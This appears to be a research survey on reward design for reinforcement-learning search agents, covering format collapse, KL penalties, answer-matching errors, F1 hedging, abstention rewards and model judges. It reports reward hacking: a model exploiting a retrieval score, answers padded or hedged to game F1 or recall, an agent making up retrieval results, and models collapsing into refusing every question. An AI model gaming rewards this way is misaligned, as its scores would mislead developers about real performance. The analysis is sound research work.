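The fine-tuned model started with an exact-match score of 0.001. With groups of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, so more than 99% of groups would provide no exact-match reward to learn from. This is a rough estimate because the 0.001 comes from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, whereas training samples more varied attempts. The estimate also fits the Search-R1 version better than the first run, where F1 could give partial credit.

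Even at 0.8%, a batch of 256 questions would contain about two groups with a success, or roughly 1,000 over 500 steps. How those attempts succeeded probably mattered too. The starting model averaged 4.96 calls per question, so it may have run out of turns before answering most of them. The few attempts that scored would then tend to be the ones that stopped searching early. After training, the Search-R1 version made no calls.

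The right answer still appeared somewhere in 36% of the model's outputs, but never in a form that counted as a match. Once the model had stopped writing readable answers, no outputs earned a reward that could bring the tags back. Training with the step reward started from the same fine-tuned model and reached 32.5%, so the model could learn to give readable answers when something besides a correct answer earned reward.

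### Format drift and the KL penalty

The command reward worked at first, but by step 150 the model had begun writing its search tags inside its thinking tags. By step 200 the program could no longer parse the calls, and by step 250 the model was stuck repeating itself and almost never matched the stored answer.

This is surprising, because three-quarters of the reward depended on working calls. A call that the program can't parse uses no command and returns no results, so the later stages of the drift must have lowered the reward. The reward could correct the drift only while some attempts in a group still contained working calls.

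Sun and Kazakov then raised the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.25, and the format stayed usable until at least step 400. The penalty can anchor the format because it doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose the reference model writes the correct tag with 99% probability at some point in its output, and training has reduced this to 50%. The KL divergence at that token is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

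GRPO multiplies this by the coefficient and subtracts the result from a term about as large as the token's advantage, which is typically between 0.5 and 2. At Search-R1's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0016, too small to matter. At 0.05 it is about 0.08, and at 0.25 it is about 0.40, which is large enough to offset a substantial part of the advantage.

If the reference model often leaves out its tags, a strong penalty for departing from it makes the correct format harder to learn. Sun and Kazakov also tried five penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.25 with the same reward, and the results didn't improve steadily as the penalty grew. They suggest that the effect of the penalty depends on how much the model can learn from a malformed call, but they give no scores for the sweep.

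### A reward that rose while the answers failed

The retrieval reward caused a different failure. Training with it started from the stable step-400 model and gave credit for calls that returned an entity appearing word for word in the answer. Over the first 250 steps, the share of questions the model answered correctly with an entity it had retrieved rose from 3.8% to 9.6%. By step 300 of this run, exact match had fallen to zero and the average number of calls had dropped from three to one. Sun and Kazakov saw the same collapse with four random seeds, and they changed no training settings between the two checkpoints.

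They think the model found a shortcut. The retrieval score is a share of the calls, so a model that makes one call and copies an entity from the result gets full marks for retrieval, even if the entity is wrong. Their breakdown of the reward supports this. The answer score fell from 0.41 to 0.0007 between steps 250 and 300, but the total reward peaked at step 300. The failure therefore began as reward hacking and ended as a collapse, since by step 400 the scores for commands and retrieval had also fallen, from about 0.51 to 0.09.

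Exact match was zero, although 12% of the answers at step 300 still contained the correct one. The model may have been adding text that spoiled the match, since copying entities alone should have produced some exact matches.

In a follow-up test, Sun and Kazakov gave retrieval credit only when an attempt included at least two different calls with non-empty results. Three runs with this rule lasted to steps 300, 350 and 400 without collapsing. This is good evidence that the loophole caused the collapse. Answer-only rewards don't contain that loophole, so the collapse is a poor argument against them.

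### Whether empty results are to blame

Sun and Kazakov offer a broader explanation for why these models struggled, based on four properties of the tool:

- An empty list doesn't reveal whether the entity, the relation or both were wrong. A Python error message usually names the faulty line.
- The codes and relation names look little like ordinary language.
- On questions with several steps, the model has to copy codes exactly from one call to the next.
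- The model probably saw few examples of Freebase queries in pretraining, compared with Python or web searches.

The first property is the easiest to test, and Sun and Kazakov's test gave it only modest support. They replaced the empty lists with messages that distinguished a missing entity from an unavailable relation. With the command reward, two runs peaked at 37.0% and 36.5%, against 34.0% without the messages, a difference of only five or six answers on 200 test questions. With the retrieval reward, both runs still collapsed by step 150, perhaps partly because the messages gave the model more text to copy. Sun and Kazakov didn't try the messages with an answer-only reward, where they might have helped most.

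*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes KG-R1, an agent that did much better with the same four commands and the same number of test questions from the same dataset. It started from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and reached 65.3%. Its entities had readable names, and a failed call returned a specific message, such as that the entity "Barack Obamaa" was not in the graph. Its reward also gave points in every turn for correct format and for queries that returned something.

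Without the rewards for individual turns, KG-R1 still scored 52.0%, so it didn't need them to keep a usable format. But this wasn't answer-only training, because the agent still got a point when the correct answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved results. The scores aren't directly comparable with Sun and Kazakov's, because KG-R1 used a more lenient measure than exact match and gave each question its own small part of the graph. KG-R1 is good evidence that a small model can learn these commands, but it differs from Sun and Kazakov's setup in too many ways to show that the error messages were responsible.

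Most of Sun and Kazakov's results come from a single run of one main model on one dataset. The exceptions include the retrieval collapse and the best design in the table, which they ran with four seeds each. They also applied that design to Llama-3.1-8B-Base, which stopped calling tools within 50 steps while its exact match rose from 28.4% to 32.7%. The lack of useful error messages may still explain part of the difference between Freebase and web search, but the evidence so far is mostly circumstantial.

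### Thinking tags before a collapse

Format can also drift in tags that the program never reads. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Search-R1's training with PPO and an exact-match reward. The runs with the original prompt tended to collapse, although Jin and colleagues had found PPO stable. The number of thinking tags rose sharply just before a collapse.

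In one published attempt, a model close to collapse was asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs. It wrote several thinking blocks that held only a phrase or a year, and one that was empty, but it still searched and gave the right answer, 2017. In another attempt, from after the collapse, a model looking for the date of the first Curious George book found a passage that gave 1941. It then filled block after block with "1941", even after the retry message, and never gave an answer.

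In the steps before the collapse, the number of thinking tags in an attempt correlated with its reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add more tags because tags tended to appear in successful attempts, which would be a case of trait hitchhiking.

The correlation doesn't prove that this happened. It pools attempts at different questions and from different training steps, so it would also be positive if the reward and the number of tags had both been rising for separate reasons. A better test would compare attempts at the same question from the same step. The length of the window is also unclear, because the main text gives 10 steps and the appendix gives 100.

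The prompt experiment is more convincing. Xu and colleagues removed the instruction to reason between tags and told the model to use the search results directly. Training with PPO became stable, and average exact match rose from 0.403 to 0.422 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The accuracy gain is small, and the larger model got worse on two of the seven question sets, so the main benefit was stability. Training with GRPO still often collapsed, even with the simpler prompt.

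If a developer doesn't need to read the reasoning, removing an unused tag may be easier than rewarding its correct use. Zeng and colleagues had similar success with simpler prompts in mathematics.

### How training can damage calls that already work

Collapse under GRPO also affects models that have already learned to search, so it needs a further explanation. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B in Search-R1's setup. All four models collapsed within 300 steps. In the 3B models, the share of valid searches stayed almost constant before the collapse, so counting only malformed calls would have given a developer little warning.

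In one run, the warning sign was the probability that the model assigned to its own correct attempts. It was flat at first, fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising, and then dropped sharply. Deng and colleagues trace this to good searches in failed attempts, which GRPO suppresses along with the wrong answers. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts opened with a search that found the same passages as a successful attempt.

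Adding a term to the loss can prevent collapse. The term acts only when an update makes a search or answer less probable in an attempt with a zero or positive advantage. Without it, one model collapsed at around step 200. A weak version delayed the collapse to about step 220, while a version 20 times stronger kept training stable. Unlike a KL penalty, the term doesn't penalise changes that make good attempts more probable.

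With exact match still the only reward, the 7-billion-parameter base model then averaged 0.480 on Search-R1's benchmarks, compared with the 0.420 that Jin and colleagues got from GRPO with a format reward. The training settings weren't identical, but the result supports the idea that the format reward had helped this model mainly by keeping training stable, which a developer can do in other ways.

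*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows why negative updates can build up on tool calls. Updates to a shared tag nearly cancel only if right and wrong attempts use it about equally often, and failed attempts often contain more calls, partly because the model retries after errors. In a form of GRPO that normalises rewards over turns, the total push on tool-call tokens in a group is

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right)$$

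where $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens the model wrote, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards over turns. $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect attempts. The push is negative whenever incorrect attempts use more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most attempts are correct.

For example, suppose two correct attempts each take two turns and make one 40-token tool call, while two incorrect attempts each take four turns and make three such calls. Tool calls therefore average 20 tokens per turn in the correct attempts and 30 in the incorrect ones. Each tool-call token gets an advantage of +1.41 in a correct attempt and −0.71 in an incorrect one. The 80 tool-call tokens in the correct attempts contribute about +113 and the 240 in the incorrect ones about −170, so the net update pushes against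 tool calls.

In an experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a code interpreter, the model kept calling the tool about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. The failures include faulty code as well as faulty format. The proposed remedy cancels the net negative push, compares attempts with and without tools, and keeps training the model on tool calls from earlier correct attempts. It raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.9% to 43.5%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the training on earlier calls lowered accuracy by 3 points.

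Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe an example of such damage in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on tasks with several tools, with a reward of 1 for completing the whole task correctly and 0 otherwise. Fragments of tool-call tags began to appear in ordinary replies. Eventually the model produced little except the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends its turn. Its score fell from 3.5% to zero.

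The model retained its ability to choose tools. On a second benchmark, it scored zero when it had to write calls in the format used for training, but 24.8% in a different format, close to the 26.0% it had scored before training. The damage was largely confined to one syntax, but a developer who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had forgotten how to use tools.

Fine-tuning on tool-use examples before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5 but not in Qwen3-1.7B. Hao and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 failure to a mismatch in its training data. The program inserted an empty thinking block before each action during reinforcement learning, but the fine-tuning examples had none. Alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in both models. It also made Qwen2.5 more dependent on the training format, and its score in the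 other format fell to 9–12%.

### Reconciling the results

An answer-match reward seems to preserve format when the model already writes readable calls and answers, gets some questions right, and doesn't receive updates that steadily suppress its good calls. The table compares the conditions in the main experiments.

| Experiment | Starting model | Response to a failed call | KL coefficient | Format term | Did the format hold? |
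|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with PPO | Qwen2.5-7B base | Retry message | 0.001 | None | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues, plain GRPO | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Retry message | 0.001 | None | Until training collapsed |
| Sun and Kazakov, answer only | Fine-tuned 7B, 0.1% correct | Empty list | 0.05 or 0.001 | None | No |
| Sun and Kazakov, command reward | The same | Empty list | 0.05 | Indirect | Until about step 150 |
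| Sun and Kazakov, stronger KL penalty | The same | Empty list | 0.25 | Indirect | Yes, to step 400 |
| KG-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Specific error message | 0.01 | In every turn | Yes |
| Hao and colleagues, plain GRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 3.5% correct | The tool's own output | 0.0001 | None | No |

The share of attempts that are readable and correct at the start of training best explains Sun and Kazakov's answer-only failures. It also helps explain why Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo succeeded, since a mathematics problem needs only one readable answer. But a higher starting share isn't enough by itself. Hao and colleagues' Qwen3 model started with a score of 12.5%, at which about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts would include at least one success, yet plain GRPO reduced the score to 1.5%.

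Both base and instruct models collapsed in Deng and colleagues' runs, so the distinction matters less than the labels suggest. The match between a model's earlier training and the format used in reinforcement learning may matter more. Fine-tuning can leave a model at a bad starting point for reinforcement learning, as it may have done for Sun and Kazakov's model, which used nearly all its turns on tool calls.

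Clear error messages from tools should make it easier for a model to recover within an attempt, and KG-R1's success is consistent with this. The only direct test found a small gain.

Sun and Kazakov's comparison is the clearest evidence that a stronger KL penalty can preserve format. They changed only the KL coefficient, and the drift stopped for at least 250 more steps. But Search-R1 and KG-R1 kept their format with weak penalties, so a strong one isn't always necessary.

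**How format is rewarded.** The command reward encouraged working calls but didn't specify where the tags should go. KG-R1 and Agent World Model checked the format of each turn directly, and the format stayed usable in both. A direct check can still leave errors. Sun and Kazakov's step reward scored call syntax, yet 24% of test attempts had both a wrong answer and at least one invalid call. The command reward didn't score syntax separately, and with the stronger KL penalty the figure was 5%.

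The choice of algorithm complicates all these comparisons. PPO was more stable than GRPO in Search-R1, but KG-R1 scored only 35.7% with PPO, and its agent learned to make up retrieval results.

A good first experiment for separating the causes would be to take Sun and Kazakov's stable step-400 model, which gets 38.4% of questions right, and continue training it on exact match alone with the KL coefficient back at 0.001. At that success rate, about 98% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. If the format held, the earlier failures would probably have been due to the poor starting point. If it still broke down, too few successes couldn't be the whole explanation.

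A fuller experiment would use two versions of the same model that are equally accurate when their output is readable, but produce readable output at different rates. It would train each with empty lists or error messages, with a weak or strong KL penalty, and with or without a format reward for each turn. That makes 16 combinations, or 64 runs with four seeds each. Repeating the design with a base model would test the effect of model type. The experiment would also need to record the share of calls that parse and the probability of correct calls every 50 steps or so, because a final score of zero doesn't show which failed first.

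## What answer matching gets wrong: near-misses, hedged answers and unanswered questions

Even if an agent keeps to its format, its training depends on how well the scoring program compares its answer with the stored one. The program can reject a right answer or give credit to a wrong one. It must also score missing answers and "I don't know", and the usual choice of zero for both also affects training.

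### Right answers that score zero

Wan and colleagues compared F1 scores with the verdicts of a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,176 question-answer pairs. The table shows some cases where the two differed.

| Stored answer | Model's answer | Right? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56000 | 56,000 | Yes | 0 |
| 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | Yes | 0 |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | Yes | 0 |
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | No | 0.67 |
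| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | No | 0.67 |
| 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) | No | 1 |

The first row is odd, because removing punctuation should turn "56,000" into "56000". The program may have replaced the comma with a space, which would leave two words, "56" and "000". A right answer can earn 1 or 0 depending on small choices like this in the normalisation code.

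Exact match correctly rejects the three wrong answers, but it also rejects even more right ones, because a single extra or missing word is enough to fail. Song and colleagues scored their trained Qwen2.5-7B model three ways. On HotpotQA, 58.0% of its answers matched exactly, 65.4% contained the stored answer, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 75.0% as correct. If GPT-4o-mini was right, exact match rejected more than a fifth of the correct answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-step questions, the figures were 55.4%, 63.6% and 65.0%, so most of the rejected answers probably just had extra words.

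Exact matching can reject nearly correct numbers when a tool returns many decimal places. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions through chains of tool calls, such as looking up a compound's identifier and then using it to find the molecular weight. One of their rewards checked whether the values from the reference calls appeared verbatim in the final answer. The models reported 92% of the numeric values to within 1%, but only 57% matched exactly. The check therefore rejected about 38% of the values that were close enough for most purposes. If a question needs three such values and the errors are independent, all three would match exactly 19% of the time, compared with 78% under a 1% tolerance.

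Dariani and colleagues write that this reward "feeds noise rather than signal into training". Of the three designs they compared that penalised unnecessary calls, the one that included this reward was the least stable. It still taught the model to choose tools and arguments nearly as well as the other two did, presumably because the other half of its reward scored the choice of tools.

A 1% tolerance would fix most of these rejections, but it would be a bad rule for dates, since 1909 is within 1% of 1911. The program therefore has to identify what kind of quantity it is comparing.

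Suppose four of eight attempts at a question are right, but two of those four use a form that the program rejects. The two accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73, while the two rejected ones get −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. Training then favours the stored wording as well as the right fact. This does little harm if the program consistently requires one form, such as a bare number, because the model can learn that convention. The model can't learn a convention if one stored answer uses "km" and the next "kilometres".

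Sometimes the stored answer itself is at fault. Wan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check their training questions and removed 62% of the original collection, which came partly from Natural Questions, one of Search-R1's two training sources. They also removed 39% of a harder collection. One faulty question asks where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed. The stored answer is Koh Phi Phi, but the crew also filmed in Phuket and Bangkok. The 62% includes vague and badly written questions and relies on one model's judgment, so it isn't an error rate for stored answers. But a better way of comparing answers wouldn't make the removed questions usable.

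### Partial credit for near-misses

Many developers accept F1's scoring errors because partial credit gives the model something to learn from when no attempt is fully right. *SAAS* (2026), which trains search agents to avoid unnecessary searches, uses F1 because it gives a "smoother accuracy signal".

GRPO can give this partial credit as much weight as full credit. Suppose all eight attempts give the wrong birth date for the composer in the table. Two answer "June 3, 1943" and earn 0.67, while the other six share no words with the stored answer and earn 0. The two near-misses each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as two right answers would get in a group with six failures. That may be useful if the model found the right page and misread it, but F1 would give the same credit to a lucky guess of the month and year.

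In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) give a wrong answer a bonus for each known intermediate name that appears in the agent's reasoning, scaled by the best attempt in the group. One of their examples asks who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. An attempt that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director has got all but the last step right, yet its answer may share no words with "James Cameron".

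In the analysis, correct attempts mentioned more of the intermediate names than failed ones on 1,939 questions, and fewer on 487. Training with the bonus also gave better results than ordinary GRPO. The method needs questions whose intermediate names are known, and these are easy to get when a program generated the questions but harder otherwise. Because the bonus relies on a string match, a model could in principle collect it by listing plausible names in its reasoning.

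### Why F1 rewards hedging

F1 can also give a higher average score for two answers than for one. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to Paris or Lyon and considers them equally likely. If it names one, it scores 0.5 on average. If it writes "Paris, Lyon", recall is 1 and precision is 1/2, so it scores 0.67 whichever city is right. Under exact match, naming one city also scores 0.5 on average, but the list scores 0.

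The candidates don't have to be equally likely. If their probabilities are $p$ and $q$, with $p \geq q$, listing both earns $\frac{2}{3}(p+q)$ on average and naming the better one earns $p$. Listing both therefore pays whenever

$$q > \frac{p}{2}$$

If a model gives Paris a 50% chance of being correct and Lyon 30%, its expected F1 is 0.53 for answering "Paris Lyon" and 0.50 for answering "Paris". This gain depends on leaving out extra words. "Paris or Lyon" has three words, so its F1 is at most 0.5, no better than the expected score from naming one of two equally likely cities.

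Rewards that put less weight on precision encourage listing even more. *MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with a reward for recall that ignored precision. The model added a lot of irrelevant text to its answers. With a length penalty, it gave shorter answers but listed several candidates.

Their formula explains why the penalty didn't stop this. If $|g|$ is the length of the model's answer and $|t|$ the length of the stored one, the reward for the answer is

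$$\text{recall} - 0.2 \times \min\left(\max\left(\log_2 \frac{|g|}{8|t|},\, 0\right),\, 4\right)$$

The penalty is zero unless the answer is more than eight times as long as the stored one. If the stored answer is a two-word name, the model can list eight such names without a penalty.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a model that labels emotions and doesn't use tools. The score ignored synonyms, so adding emotion words didn't lower it and made a match more likely. The remedy was to penalise any answer longer than the reference.

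Song and colleagues also got long, padded answers when they rewarded any answer that contained the stored one. This makes it more likely that the reward behind the long answers in *ZeroSearch*, although described as exact match, also accepted any answer that contained the stored one. The switch to F1 discouraged padding, but a model could still gain reward by listing a few possible answers.

Containment is also a poor way to evaluate finished systems. Song and colleagues tested IRCoT, a prompting method that alternates between searching and reasoning in writing. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 49.2% of its outputs contained the stored answer, but GPT-4o-mini graded only 11.4% as correct.

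### Exact match against F1 in training

The two direct comparisons of exact match and F1 as training rewards disagree. In February 2026, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models in Search-R1's setup with PPO and their simpler prompt, which doesn't ask for thinking tags. They also tried F1 while deducting 0.1 for not searching and another 0.1 for not answering. The table gives the average scores on seven question sets.

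| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The models trained on plain F1 did worse even when scored on F1. Hedging is unlikely to be the main reason, because a model that hedged a lot would have a large gap between its F1 and exact-match scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that gap was almost the same after training on F1 (0.080) as after training on exact match (0.074).

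The larger problem was that the model answered less often. When its overall score fell sharply, the share of attempts with an answer also fell, while accuracy on the questions it answered stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They argue that because a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero, the model learns to give no answer and skip the complex reasoning.

This explanation doesn't fit the reward, which favours readable answers for the same reason that it favours answer tags, and doesn't charge for effort. If the model answers in a share $a$ of its attempts and scores $A$ on average when it does, the covariance between answering and reward is

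$$\mathrm{Cov} = a(1-a)A$$

which is positive whenever the model answers some of the time and is sometimes right. With $A = 0.47$, it is only 0.005 when the model answers 99% of the time, but 0.12 when it answers half the time. So there is little pressure against the first few missing answers, but it should get much stronger as they spread. A model that keeps moving towards silence is losing reward, so this is a training failure and not an exploit.

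The explanation also fails for exact match, which gives zero to both missing and wrong answers. Answering is worth slightly less under exact match because there is no partial credit. If scoring missing and wrong answers equally caused the collapse, training with exact match should have been at least as prone to it, but it was more stable.

Other experiments point the same way. Wan and colleagues added a small reward for ending an attempt with an answer, even a wrong one, and found that it had almost no effect on performance. Their agent evidently rarely failed to answer, although without the bonus a wrong answer and no answer both earned zero.

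Xu and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the collapse. When the model can't answer a question, $A$ is zero whether it responds or not, so the reward doesn't discourage leaving the question unanswered, and this habit could carry over to other questions. PPO's value model may also have predicted the F1 rewards inaccurately. The same pattern appeared in both model sizes, so it probably wasn't the result of a single unlucky run.

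The penalties probably helped because they made answering worth at least 0.1 more than not answering, even on questions the model had no chance of getting right. But the published comparison has no exact-match run with the same penalties, so it doesn't show that F1 is the better reward once training is stable. When Xu and colleagues used REINFORCE instead of PPO, the larger model scored 0.437 with exact match and 0.442 with F1 and penalties, while the smaller model scored 0.328 and 0.331. These differences are small enough to be noise.

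Song and colleagues found that training on F1 worked much better than training on exact match, but only slightly better than training on containment. They measured how often the output contained the stored answer. Their 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 60.6% after training on F1, 59.5% after training on containment and 39.7% after training on exact match. Their reward also deducted 2 points for faulty format. This penalty presumably applied to missing answers, and so protected the F1 run from the problem Xu and colleagues had.

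Their exact-match run scored 62.0% on HotpotQA, fairly close to the F1 run's 65.4%. Most of its deficit came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it scored 29.0% against the F1 run's 63.6%, and from Bamboogle. This looks more like one run going wrong on certain kinds of question than a general weakness of exact match. The reward scales also differed, with a wrong answer earning −1 under exact match and 0 under F1. Together, the two studies suggest that keeping training stable matters more than the choice between exact match and F1.

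### Why the reward favours guessing

A penalty for missing answers pushes the model to write something even when its searches have found nothing. "I don't know" is sometimes the best answer, but the usual reward gives it zero, while a guess with even a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same argument about benchmarks, where "abstaining is strictly sub-optimal" if the grader gives only 1 or 0 and never credits an abstention.

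Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, measured how a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise affects models answering Natural Questions from memory, without tools. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right on 23.0% of questions, abstained on 32.5% and was wrong on 44.5%. After training, it was right on 37.0%, never abstained and was wrong on 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also stopped abstaining, but its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%, because it had rarely abstained before training and became much more accurate. This reward doesn't always increase wrong answers, but it gives the model no reason to abstain.

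*BAPO* (2026) reports the same sharp drop in "I don't know" replies when search agents are trained only on correctness. This also counts against the idea that models stop answering because a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, since abstaining would have taken less effort than attempting an answer.

The obvious fix is to make abstaining worth more than being wrong. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $r$ and a wrong answer earns $-w$, the model should answer when its chance $p$ of being right satisfies

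$$p > \frac{r+w}{1+w}$$

*TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being correct is above 50%. With 0.05 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, that threshold is only 5%, so a model should still answer almost everything to maximise its reward.

In practice, a reward of 0.05 can do serious harm. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent with GRPO and various rewards for refusing to answer. The table gives averages over three sets of multi-step questions. "Fine-tuned" means the model first learned from 5,000 worked examples.

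| Starting model | Reward for refusing | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| Not fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Not fine-tuned | Set for each question | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuned | Set for each question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

GRPO's rescaling explains both the collapse in the second row and why a tiny format bonus can have a large effect. Suppose one of eight attempts abstains and the other seven are wrong. The abstention gets a reward of only 0.05, but its advantage is +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. A weak model produces many groups like this early in training. Gao and colleagues found that, among groups that mixed abstentions with other outcomes, the most common kind contained only abstentions and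 wrong answers. Once the model abstains every time, all advantages are zero, so it can't learn to stop abstaining.

This also limits the reward used in *TruthRL*. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with it, the model abstained on 83.0% of Natural Questions and got only 11.9% right.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by making the reward for refusing depend on the question. They first estimated the model's chance $p$ of answering each training question correctly, then set the base reward for refusing to $1 - p^{0.2}$, with a minimum of 0.05 for $p$. This reward is 0.45 for a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 for one it gets right half the time. Refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when $p$ is below about 25%. During training, they also raised the reward if the model refused much less often than these estimates implied, and lowered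 it if the model refused much more often.

For the fine-tuned model, this removed about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with about two right ones. A fixed reward of 0.2 removed a similar number of wrong answers but more than six right ones. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data worked less well. When they made up 30% of the data, the model without fine-tuning refused 52.2% of the time, while the fine-tuned one hardly refused at all.

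Gao and colleagues instead use the group of attempts to judge whether a question is too hard. Abstaining earns −1 if any attempt is right and +1 if none is. A first stage mixes in the ordinary 0-or-1 reward so that the model doesn't learn to abstain too early. On Natural Questions, their Llama model was right on 42.7% and wrong on 16.7%. It was more accurate than before training, but well below the 56.3% it reached with the ordinary reward, so avoiding wrong answers still meant substantially fewer right ones.

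*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives an openly uncertain answer the same reward as a correct one. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. A model could earn the full reward by abstaining on every question, so something else in the training must have kept Qwen3-8B answering.

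*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, mainly in larger models. How many right answers a developer should give up to avoid wrong ones depends on the use. A wrong answer about a drug dose is much worse than no answer, but a wrong guess in a quiz does little harm.

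### Replacing the string match with a model judge

A language model can compare answers by meaning, which avoids most of the errors in the first table. It takes the question, the stored answer and the agent's answer, and returns "right" or "wrong". It can also detect an abstention in any wording, which a string comparison can't do reliably.

Wan and colleagues trained their agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, and its learning curve rose above that of the agent trained on F1. They show this only in a graph. Their headline improvement, from 61.4% to 71.1%, also involved a new algorithm, better training data and more forgiving error handling at test time.

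Wu and colleagues report a larger effect. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge during training, their agent scored 34.7 points higher than with the recall reward and 19.5 points higher than with the length penalty. But a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also judged the test, so the agent may have learned that judge's preferences as well as the task. Padding and listing did occur under the other two rewards, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

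Wan and colleagues used a stronger Gemini model as the judge in testing than in training, and the two models' verdicts matched on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. The researchers read the 28 disagreements and found that one of the two judges had been too strict in 24 cases and too lenient in four. The small number of lenient errors is encouraging, because these errors give credit to wrong answers and so are easier for training to exploit.

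Comparing the two judges can miss a more serious weakness, because a wrong answer that fooled both wouldn't count as a disagreement, and two models from the same family may well make the same mistakes. The researchers checked 100 random verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, but a sample of that size could easily miss an error that affects 1% of answers. Training with GPT-5 Nano, a model from a different company, as the judge worked about as well, which makes a problem peculiar to Gemini less likely.

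A low error rate on ordinary answers is also weak evidence of how accurately a judge will grade answers that a model has learned to write for it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), model judges tend to favour longer answers and often accept fluent ones with subtle factual errors. These problems are less likely when the judge compares a short response with a stored answer, but some cases remain ambiguous. Song and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the prediction "fully aligns" with the stored answer but didn't mention lists, so a response such as "Paris, Lyon" could pass or fail.

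A developer can instruct the judge to reject answers with more than one candidate, and can limit the length of answers before the judge sees them. It would also make sense to test the judge on deliberately wrong, padded and hedged answers before training, then repeat the test on the agent's own answers during training. Accepting exact matches automatically would save calls to the judge, but it would still have to grade the answers it is most likely to misjudge. A judge that treats the stored answer as correct will also still mark Phuket wrong for *The Beach*.

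## Whether a correct answer shows that the tools were used well

Even if it compares answers perfectly, an answer-match reward gives the same score to an agent that found the correct answer by searching and one that already knew it and didn't search. Jin and colleagues think this reward is enough to teach a model to search well, because a search that finds relevant information makes a correct answer more likely. Other researchers argue that developers also need a process reward, because a model can often answer correctly despite a bad search.

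### One right answer under six rewards

Suppose an agent has to name the capital of Australia. It searches for "capital", gets three passages about finance and answers "Canberra" from memory, with every tag in place. The table compares this attempt with three others at the question. In one, the agent finds Canberra in a passage. In another, it answers from memory without searching. In the last, it retrieves a passage that names Canberra, but it answers "Sydney".

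| Reward | Useless search, "Canberra" | Useful search, "Canberra" | No search, "Canberra" | Useful search, "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact match and format | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Exact match, format and retrieval bonus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
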